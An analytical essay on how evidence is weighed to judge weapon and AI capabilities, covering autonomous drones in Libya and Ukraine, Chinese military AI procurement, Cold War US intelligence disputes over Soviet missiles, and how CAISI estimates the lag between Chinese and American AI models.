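Behaviour under jamming can separate remote control from terminal guidance. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found that terminal guidance raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose that seven out of ten drones hit their targets under heavy jamming. If the hit rate is 15% with remote control and 75% with terminal guidance, the likelihood ratio in favour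 of terminal guidance is

$$\frac{0.75^7 \times 0.25^3}{0.15^7 \times 0.85^3} \approx 2{,}000$$

This is very strong evidence that the drones were steering themselves at the end. But drones that selected their own targets might hit just as often, so the seven hits would not show whether people or the drones had chosen the targets.

Launch and loss figures are usually too coarse to show the effect of autonomy. Centrum.cz's *Rusko nasadilo kamikadze drony s AI, které si samy najdou cíl* cites an estimate that 6.65% of the Shahed-type attack drones Russia launched in May 2026 hit their targets. The newer jet-powered versions made up only 30 to 80 of the thousands launched each month. Assuming 5,000 launches in a month, if machine vision doubled the hit rate of 80 of the drones, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

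Experts can disagree about what caused a drone's movements on video. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet attack drone, said the drone had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to suggest advanced autonomous guidance. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage said the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has separately described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach. Both accounts could be true of different flights. In either case, a person at a ground station normally chose the target from a reconnaissance drone's pictures.

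Manufacturers' claims need checking against the hardware. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that it had fielded any, and the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS interviewed had seen none. Teardowns of the company's Orion drone found none of the advanced onboard computers that swarming software typically needs.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. In 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government used Turkish weapons to drive rival commander Khalifa Haftar's army away from Tripoli.

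The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote in its March report that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" even with no data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The wording is weaker evidence of autonomous attacks than it seems. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone carried out any given attack. "Programmed to attack" describes the weapon's setup, but the Panel does not describe or date any strike in which it attacked without an operator. Press reports repeat the date March 2020, which is when the government announced its offensive. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel dates its identification of the Kargu-2 transfer to 27 May.

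The report attracted wide attention in late May 2021, when Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He hedged with the phrase "if anyone was killed", according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*. Some headlines went further. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added the words "with no human input". Aviation Week's headline attributed to the UN the claim that Turkish drones had attacked Libyan forces "in autonomous mode".

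The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel had not reported any deaths from such an attack. Part of the confusion may come from the pronoun "these" in the Panel's report. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook on the law of war, attributes the phrase "suffered significant casualties" to Haftar's forces. In the report, the phrase follows a mention of those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems, and the sentence goes on to discuss using "these" in a passive optical mode, so the casualties were probably missile launchers.

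STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacked targets autonomously. He said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, according to the EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the claim, but the statement in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* concerns the Turkish armed forces' chain of command and does not clearly cover Libyan operators. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that STM's own marketing had described a drone that uses machine learning "to select and engage targets". The company had reason to advertise autonomy to buyers and to deny it after the UN report.

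The marketing and the denial can both be true, because KPBS (2021) noted that the Kargu-2 can work both autonomously and manually. The Panel would have needed a flight log, the drone's settings or a recording of its radio traffic to show which mode the operators used. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* explains that war and the pandemic forced the Panel to work mostly remotely, using witnesses and social media. It questions whether anyone could establish full autonomy without sensors to intercept the drones' communications.

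Jamming could have provided a test of autonomy. The Panel lists an anti-drone gun, which usually works by jamming a drone's radio link, among the equipment that reached Haftar's side. If a Kargu-2 had kept chasing a moving vehicle while someone was using such a gun on it, that would have been good evidence against remote control. The report describes no such case, only the jamming of Haftar's own drones. To identify a breach of the arms embargo, which was its job, the Panel only had to show that the drone was in Libya.

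### Russian drones in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have had far more to examine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a teardown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The agency said the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and machine vision, in the drone. The drone also carried a downward-facing laser sensor that may have helped it follow the terrain (Long War Journal, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*).

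These parts had other possible uses. The V2U navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, which needs a capable processor even if the drone never looks for a target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reported that operators could also fly it manually over the mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* sensibly cautioned that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself only if its developers had trained its models effectively.

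CSIS reports that V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile network, but those recovered in October and November had no external communication system. This was the most informative change, because nobody could have steered the later drones after launch. Their software reportedly included YOLOv5, a widely used program that detects objects in images. Together, these findings make it most likely that the drones selected their own targets, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

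CSIS's evidence from the drones' behaviour is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as a decision the drones made as a group. However, drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a person could have redirected the seven. That explanation would have been much less plausible for the same incident in November. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

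Other analysts have been more sceptical. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally need some communication with that operator. A different report, by CSIS and summarised by The Decoder, found that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets independently. It drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who presumably know their own drones best, so it may have missed the V2U. Or it may have come too early to include the version without a modem.

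Elsewhere, assessors have drawn much more cautious conclusions from the same Nvidia computer. Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson in a modified Shahed in June 2025, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reported only that they believed it enabled target recognition and terminal guidance. When they found one in a new cruise missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) stated that it "may indicate" the use of AI. This caution is appropriate because the computer has other uses. A Japanese manufacturer uses a Jetson to look for faults in gearboxes, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*.

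A processor isn't a reliable guide to how advanced the software is. Russia launched about 2,200 cheap Molniya drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have a simple homing system. Once an operator has locked onto a target, the software follows a moving patch of high contrast and doesn't distinguish a tank from a tractor.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

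On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. Ukrainian specialists cited the lack of remote-control antennas and the use of Jetson computers as signs that drones of this kind worked autonomously. They could also read the unencrypted data on a recovered module, which held pictures of the terrain and code listing the categories of object that the system could recognise and attack.

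Ukrainian investigators told the newspaper that earlier Russian drones with AI had generally required a pilot to confirm the target, but that the ones tested between May and July could make the final decision without one. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but photographs could not show what software they ran. That part of the account depends on the investigators, who work for one side in the war.

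Headlines about a Russian drone strike again implied more autonomy than the evidence supports. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) and *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) both attribute the whole choice to the drone, and the latter's summary says it determines targets "on its own". According to The Insider, operators had directed the drone at a specific petrol station, and it selected something to hit only in the last stretch of its flight, apparently after training to recognise propane tanks. It exploded nearby because it failed to get around a building. Its autonomy therefore falls between terminal guidance and target selection in the table above, since it chose only the aim point within a site that people had chosen.

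The word "first" also needs care, since headlines in 2021 had already used it for Libya. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS claimed more narrowly that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

| Drone | Main evidence | Best-supported level |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Video, an operator's account | Terminal guidance at most |
| Molniya, mass-produced versions | Account of its homing system | Terminal guidance |
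| V2U, mid-2025 | Jetson and modem | Unclear, since it could also fly manually |
| V2U, late 2025 | Jetson and recognition software, no modem | Probably target selection |
| Modified Shahed, June 2025 | Jetson and camera | Terminal guidance possible |
| Drone in the July 2026 strike | Jetson, no antennas, readable code | Choice of aim point at a site people had chosen |

Later reports suggest that Russia is using such systems more widely, but don't show how well they work. In December 2026 Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniyas and Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans, the Russian name for the Shahed family. He added that target recognition still made many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). A Ukrainian air force colonel quoted in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult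 inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* thinks Russia may also plan its raids with AI, but admits that the extent of its use is hard to assess.

### What China's army is buying

Analysts have no comparable wreckage of Chinese weapons, so they study what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tries to buy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used requests for proposals, which describe what the PLA wants, and award notices, which name the organisations that won the contracts.

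Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, looking for AI in command, communications, surveillance, targeting and related work. The requests they found covered every domain of warfare, and many were for software that combines data from different sources or helps commanders make decisions, including tactical ones such as targeting. A system that recommends targets may leave the decision entirely to a person, and a request doesn't show how closely officers would check the system's advice.

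The award study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covers 2,857 AI-related notices from the same two years. The researchers identified 1,560 winning organisations, then collected public information on the 338 that had won at least twice and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors". State enterprises and institutions with long-standing military ties made up eleven of the fifteen biggest winners, but the nontraditional vendors as a group won the most contracts, 764. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

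Limiting the analysis to repeat winners leaves out 1,222 organisations, or 78% of the total. If each notice names one winner, these organisations account for about 43% of the awards. The omission could hide many small suppliers, but it makes little difference to judging autonomy, because a supplier's name is weak evidence of that.

Procurement records can also show which models the Chinese military prefers. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to BusinessWorld. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from similar documents that the military "is actively adopting" commercial language models. Tenders are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of adoption, because they come before delivery, testing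 and training, any of which can fail.

A procurement request may indicate that China's army lacks the product. An award is stronger evidence that the army has it, since a supplier has at least agreed to provide it, but the product could still end up in a laboratory. The most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public notices, so the records could also understate what the army has. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions the autonomous combat aircraft that China displayed at its September 2025 parade. Seeing an aircraft on the back of a lorry is evidence that the airframe exists, but not of what it would do without a pilot.

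### Why software settles what hardware leaves open

Hardware limits what a drone could have done. A drone without a receiver had no pilot steering it at the end of its flight, and one without a camera could not have recognised a petrol station. But a Jetson computer can match the ground to stored photographs, follow an object that an operator has marked, or search for propane tanks. Developers can switch between these functions by loading different software, which doesn't change how the circuit board looks.

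The software contains the rule for attacking. In simplified form, a drone attacks an object if

$$k \in K, \quad p \ge \tau, \quad x \in A \quad \text{and} \quad h = 1$$

where $k$ is the category the drone assigns to the object, $K$ the list of permitted categories, $p$ its confidence, $\tau$ the minimum confidence, $x$ the object's position and $A$ the area in which it may attack. The last term, $h$, is 1 if an operator has confirmed the target or if the program doesn't require confirmation.

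An investigator who can read this rule can judge the weapon's autonomy fairly precisely. A person selects the target if the program requires confirmation. Otherwise, the weapon's autonomy depends largely on the area $A$. If $A$ is a single petrol station, the machine selects only what to hit there, but if $A$ is 40 kilometres of road, it selects among everyone driving on it. The list $K$, which the Ukrainian investigators found, shows the kinds of target but not the size of the area or whether the program requires confirmation.

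Even with the complete code of a weapon that has several modes, such as the Kargu-2, an assessor would still need the settings or a log from a particular flight to judge how autonomously the weapon operated. Such records may not survive the explosion, and those that do may not stay readable. The Russians left the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones unencrypted. If they encrypt the next version, investigators will find the same chip but learn much less about what it was doing.

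## How this compares with judging weapons by radar, siting and telemetry

American intelligence agencies spent much of the Cold War judging Soviet weapons that they could neither test nor take apart. They studied photographs of weapon sites, the radars around them, and test flights that their own stations could track. They recorded their disagreements in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), where the main text generally gave the CIA director's view and the heads of other agencies could dissent in footnotes. Many of these estimates are now public and the weapons are much better understood, so we can check who was right.

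### Counting missiles

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961. The true number in 1961 was four, according to Garthoff's chapter on the CIA's record, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

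Radar stations in Turkey monitored a Soviet test range, and analysts knew that ICBM testing had largely stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took the pause to mean that the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly attributed the pause to unsolved problems with the missile, but the CIA's forecasts were still far too high. In June 1961 the NIE allowed for up to 400 missiles by mid-1964, and the Air Force allowed for up to 1,150 by mid-1965.

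Satellite photographs ended the argument later that year by showing that Soviet leaders had deployed only a few of their bulky first-generation ICBMs and were waiting for a better model. The force then levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965.

With better photographs, the agencies counted existing launchers accurately from 1963, but their forecasts improved little because they now expected too few new ones. In 1964 they predicted 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Analysts had assumed that the Soviets would want only the few hundred missiles needed to deter an American attack. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) cites the historian Lawrence Freedman on the related mistake of treating Soviet industry as a copy of American industry, which contributed to the earlier overestimates.

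### The limit on a radar's range

Counting launchers does not show what their missiles can hit. For an air-defence missile, that depends partly on how far away its radar can detect a target:

$$R = \left(\frac{P\,G^2\,\lambda^2\,\sigma}{(4\pi)^3\,S}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $R$ is the greatest range, $P$ the transmitted power, $G$ the antenna's gain (how tightly it concentrates the beam), $\lambda$ the wavelength and $S$ the weakest echo the receiver can pick out from noise. The target's radar cross-section, $\sigma$, measures how large it appears on radar. The formula has a fourth root because the signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back.

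Suppose a radar can see an aircraft at 300 km. If a missile's warhead has one-hundredth of the aircraft's cross-section, the same radar can see it at

$$300 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{1/4} \approx 95\ \text{km}$$

A warhead from an ICBM travels at roughly 7 km a second, so it would cover 100 km in about 14 seconds. An aircraft flying at three times the speed of sound would take five to six minutes to cover 300 km.

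To detect the warhead at 300 km, the radar would need 100 times the power or, at the same wavelength, ten times the antenna area. A satellite can photograph an antenna that large. An analyst can measure the antenna, get the wavelength from an intercepted signal, and calculate the gain. A rough estimate of the power is then enough to set a ceiling on the range. Range varies with the fourth root of power, so a power estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the calculated range by a factor of only 1.4.

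This limit applies to one radar alone. A larger radar closer to the attack could detect the warhead sooner and pass on its position. In the 1960s, American agencies argued for years about whether a new Soviet missile was supported by such a radar.

### The sites near Tallinn

On 18 July 1964 an American satellite released a capsule of film that showed two unfamiliar launch sites under construction, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, the Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each but no missiles or radars yet, so analysts listed it as a site for either surface-to-air missiles (SAMs), which shoot down aircraft, or anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept warheads.

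American analysts had been looking for a Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system since 1960, when a U-2 spy plane photographed two huge radars at the Sary Shagan test centre. The Soviets built one around Moscow, with a missile the Americans called Galosh, but it ended up with only 64 launchers. The Tallinn system eventually spread to more than 100 locations with 18 to 30 launchers each. With at least 1,800 launchers in total, even a slight ability to stop warheads would have mattered.

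The first clue was the location of the two sites. Neither was near anything that obviously needed protecting, so the missile was probably meant to cover a wide area. But American bombers and ICBMs would both have passed over these places on their way to the main Soviet cities, so the location couldn't show which the missile was meant to stop. The NIE of December 1964 cited "persuasive reasons" to connect the sites with missile defence but called any judgement premature, and no agency dissented.

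In April 1965 CIA photo analysts compared the buildings with known Soviet missiles. Galosh looked too big for the buildings and Ganef too small, which suggested they were meant for a missile that nobody in the West had seen.

By November 1965 the agencies were divided over the radars. The system's own radars, Back Net and Side Net, turned mechanically and resembled older anti-aircraft radars. The CIA argued that stopping warheads required electronically steered radars like the giant ones being built near Moscow, and many of the new sites were beyond the reach of those radars. The Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) replied that a site without help from those radars could still defend a small area around itself. They thought it more likely that the system was mainly for defense against ballistic missiles.

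Evidence about the missile seemed to support them at first. In February 1966 analysts found what looked like a wingless ten-metre missile at Sary Shagan, with at least three boosters. That design would suit interceptions above the atmosphere, where high thrust is useful and there is no need for wings. In August 1967 the CIA withdrew this reading because a shadow had misled the analysts. The missile did have wings, so its designers must have meant it to steer through air.

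The CIA also reported finding no nuclear weapons storage at any of the sites. Most analysts thought an ABM would need a nuclear warhead because it was too inaccurate to destroy its target otherwise. The absence of storage therefore counted against an ABM role, but finding storage would not have proved one, because the CIA allowed that the anti-aircraft version might also carry a nuclear warhead.

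### The dissents of 1967

The NIE of late 1967, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, described the SA-5 as a long-range SAM. It could reach targets about 140 km away that were flying at altitudes of up to 30 km and at up to three times the speed of sound. Turning it into an ABM system would require data from other radars, a new fire-control system and radar, and a new missile. By then analysts had identified more than 40 complexes, twice as many as a year earlier.

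| Agency | Position on the SA-5 | Interest that may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (main text) | A SAM that could at most defend itself against warheads | |
| DIA | Unlikely to be an ABM, but the evidence could not exclude it | Served the Joint Chiefs, who wanted an American ABM, and a defence secretary who did not |
| Army | An ABM wherever large "Hen House" radars supported it | Would operate an American ABM |
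| Navy | Negligible ability against warheads | Its submarines could attack from directions that Soviet defences did not cover |
| Air Force | Probably an ABM covering wide areas, even without the large radars | Its missiles had to get through, and it wanted new ones |

The last column comes from Manteuffel, who draws partly on an internal memo by a CIA officer. The officer was hardly neutral, since the CIA was one of the agencies in the dispute.

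The DIA and the Air Force had almost the same estimates of the missile's reach, a height of about 93 km at a distance of about 280 km. That is far above the atmosphere in which the CIA expected it to work. But the DIA and the Air Force disagreed about whether the Soviets could find a warhead in time and guide the missile to it.

Major General Jack Thomas, for the Air Force, argued that the Soviet Union had many radars of unknown purpose and that some of them might supply the missing data. He acknowledged that the system would need a national command network but said the evidence neither proved nor disproved that one existed, a claim that could be made about almost any secret capability.

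Lieutenant General Joseph Carroll, the DIA's director, made the more useful argument because he listed what an ABM version would need, which gave analysts specific things to look for. With suitable nuclear warheads, computers and fire control, the sites could defend themselves and places up to about 37 km away. To cover wider areas, they would also need data from the large radars, a central command system and links to every complex. Even then, only about 30 complexes could cover wider areas, and only against attacks from the north and northwest. Carroll noted that a long time had passed without any tangible sign of these additions and concluded that the system was unlikely to be an ABM.

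The agencies' interests may explain only part of the dispute. Freedman, in *US Intelligence and the Soviet Strategic Threat*, objects that explanations based on bargaining between vested interests leave little room for independent expert advice. The later history of the Tallinn system partly supports him. The Air Force's interests stayed much the same, but in 1968 it joined the Army in conceding that the Soviets had very probably designed the system to work within the atmosphere, against aircraft, air-launched missiles and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Both services weakened their objections year by year and had dropped them by 1971.

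The 1968 NIE, in the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), counted some 60 complexes and called the SA-5 the largest Soviet defensive weapons programme then under way. In their last major argument, the Army and Air Force doubted that the Soviets would spend so much on stopping aircraft when missiles had become the greater danger. The two services were considering only the current American threat. Manteuffel points out that the programme had begun about ten years earlier, when the United States was planning the B-70, a very fast, high-flying bomber that it later cancelled. Garthoff adds that the Soviets also had to worry about other air forces in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

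### What proved true about the SA-5

The CIA and the Navy were right. Libya fired several SA-5s at American aircraft in 1986 and missed, and NATO acquired some of the missiles when Germany reunified in 1990. Manteuffel concludes from this evidence that the missile could not intercept ballistic missiles, and Garthoff also calls the ABM theory incorrect. The exported batteries were not connected to the giant Soviet radars, so they are weaker evidence about the networked version Carroll had described, but he had thought that version unlikely too.

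The answer came too late for one expensive decision. In November 1964, about four months after the satellite found the sites, the United States decided to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads, partly to exhaust any Soviet defence. The programme for one of these missiles, Minuteman III, cost around $12 billion, when the whole defence budget for 1965 was $51 billion. The Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, also went further than the evidence when it wrote that the Soviets "are now deploying an ABM defense of their cities". Less than a year earlier, CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* had put such defences only at Moscow and said their performance was still unknown.

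### Three warheads in the Pacific

A similar argument in 1969 began with test flights in which the Soviet SS-9, a large ICBM, released three warheads at a time. A multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV) drops its warheads in a cluster without guiding them, while a multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) sends each one to a separate target. An SS-9 could attack one American missile silo with an MRV, or three with a MIRV.

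This made a large difference to the size of the threat. The *Packard Safeguard Memo* (1970) describes how officials assessed it in February 1969. They knew of about 220 SS-9s and 800 SS-11s, in service or under construction, and predicted that with MIRVs and better accuracy these missiles could deliver some 1,400 accurate warheads. (Three per SS-9 and one per SS-11 would make 1,460.) The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

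An American destroyer watched the tests in the Pacific, and analysts plotted where the warheads came down. According to Time's *Busload of Megatons*, President Nixon told reporters that these "footprints" matched the layout of the Minuteman silos. The match suggested, but didn't show, that the SS-9 could aim its warheads separately. There were a thousand silos, at least seven miles apart, so a triangle of roughly the right size would fit some group of three. To threaten the whole force, the missile had to change the triangle for each group and land each warhead within about a mile of its silo. Analysts therefore needed to know whether the pattern changed in a controlled way from one flight to the next.

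A more careful estimate in the Nixon Library described the purpose of the tests as unclear and gave a separate date for each possibility. A simple MRV could be ready by late 1969, but a MIRV for attacking silos could not be ready before late 1970.

Political pressure made the dispute worse. Garthoff reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked the CIA's director to reconsider a draft that said the new SS-9 did not carry a MIRV, because the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had recently said otherwise in public. The CIA changed the wording but kept the finding. Time reported Laird as saying that the Russians could not launch MIRVs yet, so the dispute was probably about what the tests were leading to. Within about a year every agency accepted that the SS-9 had no MIRV. The first Soviet missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1975.

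### How far the Backfire could fly

In the mid-1970s the agencies disagreed about the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Air Force intelligence, sometimes with support from other services, argued that it had some ability to reach the United States and that the Soviets could improve this ability. The CIA thought the Soviets had built it for targets around their own borders.

Physics also limits an aircraft's range, but less tightly than it limits a radar's:

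$$R = \frac{v}{c} \times \frac{L}{D} \times \ln\frac{W_0}{W_1}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $c$ the fuel burned per unit of thrust in a given time, $L/D$ the ratio of lift to drag, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ the aircraft's weights with full and empty tanks. A photograph shows the shape of the wings but not how much fuel is inside them. Suppose that fuel makes up between 45% and 55% of the take-off weight and that the estimate of everything before the logarithm could be 10% too high or too low. The longest range is then 1.6 times the shortest. An aircraft that can fly 6,000 km on one set of assumptions can fly nearly 10,000 km on another, before anyone has considered refuelling in the air or a one-way mission.

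The Soviets deployed the Backfire bomber and trained its crews for missions near Soviet borders, as the CIA had expected. Team B, a panel of outside critics whom the government asked to challenge the official estimates, considerably overestimated the bomber's range and expected 500 Backfires by 1984, when there were actually 235. The deployment shows what the Soviets intended the bomber for, but not whether a determined crew could have reached America. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions, since Team B was describing what the aircraft could do and the CIA was describing what the Soviets meant to do with it.

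### The comparison with AI, term by term

| Feature | Soviet weapons | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Launchers, radars, aircraft | Data centres and, less exactly, chips |
| Physical ceiling | On a radar's range or a missile's reach | On the size of a training run, but not on the skill it produces |
| Placement | Narrows down the likely purpose | Mostly follows power and land |
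| Tests | Flights that foreign sensors can follow | Runs inside a building |
| Upgrades | Often need new radars or missiles | May need only new software |
| Time between versions | Usually years | Sometimes weeks |

An analyst can estimate a data centre's computing power from its cooling towers, much as one can estimate a radar's range from its antenna. The similarity to assessing missile sites ends when the analyst tries to infer the model from the chips. A launcher is part of the weapon, but a data centre produces a model that can be moved elsewhere undetected. Even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

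The physical ceilings differ even more. The radar equation is a fixed law relating visible hardware to performance, and errors in the hardware estimate shrink when converted into performance. For AI, better training methods keep changing the relationship between compute and skill. A fourfold error in a radar's power changes its estimated range by a factor of only 1.4, whereas the same error in effective compute could change a predicted benchmark score from 50% to 23% or 77%.

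Siting is also less useful for judging AI than for judging weapons. The sites near Tallinn were at least a sign of a long-range weapon. A data centre may be in Inner Mongolia because electricity is cheap there, which doesn't indicate what its models will be used for.

AI has no good equivalent of a missile test. Long-range missiles had to cross open sky, so American stations in Turkey, Iran and Alaska could follow some of the flights, including failures. Telemetry could add details of how the engines and guidance performed. Outsiders get no comparable data from an AI training run. But when a model's weights are open, assessors have the great advantage of being able to test the model itself, as they could have tested the SA-5 if they had received a working battery in 1964.

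Carroll was already worried about hidden upgrades in 1967. New warheads, computers and fire control could have been added to an SA-5 site without moving any launchers. But wide-area defence also needed large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph. The NIE expected at least two years' warning of one possible new kind of interceptor. By contrast, DeepSeek released R1 one month after V3, using very little additional training compute.

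Slow agreement is much less useful for AI models than it was for missiles. The agencies took seven years to settle the Tallinn dispute, and the answer still mattered because the missiles were still there. A developer would probably replace an AI model many times in seven years.

### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

These cases are worth studying mainly because the analysts' mistakes had little to do with missiles. They assumed the other side would act as their own country did. They counted existing weapons well, but their forecasts were first too high and later too low. They also tended to assume the worst because, as Garthoff explains, they believed an overestimate would only lead to too much protection. An analyst could repeat these mistakes by assuming that Chinese developers will use American methods, or by making a confident forecast from a good count of today's chips.

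The strongest objection to this comparison is that its most famous case, the missile gap, is a misleading guide to AI. Satellites ended that dispute because it was about the number of launchers, which analysts could count in photographs. Analysts could also count well at Tallinn, but the agencies went on arguing for years about what the missiles could do. Most disputes about AI are also about capability, so sharper pictures of data centres would not settle them. AI analysts can't borrow an error rate from the older work either. CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* reports that calculating one for some 1,200 to 1,500 National Intelligence Estimates proved impossible.

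The objection is right about capability, but Carroll's method would still be useful. Suppose an assessor suspects that a rival's unreleased model can break into networks without human help. The developer would need enough chips for the training run, or access to a stronger model to distil from. It would also need effective training methods, tools that let the model act for hours, and a way to check whether its attacks work. Satellites and trade records might show the chips, but the other items could exist without any outward sign. Waiting for tangible evidence, which reassured Carroll, would therefore not reassure anyone here.

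## Why tests of the same model give different verdicts

Assessors often reach different verdicts even when they can test an AI model directly, as they can when its weights are open. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and has reportedly estimated that the model is three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, measured a lag of about eight months, and other published tests imply lags ranging from two months to more than seven.

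### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI combines its test results with an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Students differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty, and the method estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that model $i$ completes task $j$ is

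$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. For V4 Pro, CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale like a chess rating, on which every 200 points triple the odds. NIST gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro a score of 800, so the ratio is

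$$3^{(1260 - 800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

(CAISI's later reports describe the same kind of scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio 14. The 3 is a rounded figure.)

The same ratio can produce a large or tiny difference in scores, depending on the task. If V4 Pro completes a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it 58% of the time. If V4 Pro completes it 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 93%, and if V4 Pro completes it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%. Few benchmarks have enough tasks to distinguish 99.6% from 95% with much confidence. On a test of three tasks that V4 Pro completes 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 77%.

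That is close to the actual result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where the models scored 46% and 79%, but far from the result on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems, where they scored 74% and 79%. Odds 12.5 times as high should have produced a much larger gap on FrontierScience, unless most of the problems were either very easy or nearly impossible for both models. The method assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage on every task, so its single number is an average over very different skills.

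To turn scores into months, CAISI fits a straight line to the scores of the leading American models, $\theta = a + bt$, and finds when that line passed the Chinese model's level:

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{release}} - \frac{\theta_{\text{China}} - a}{b}$$

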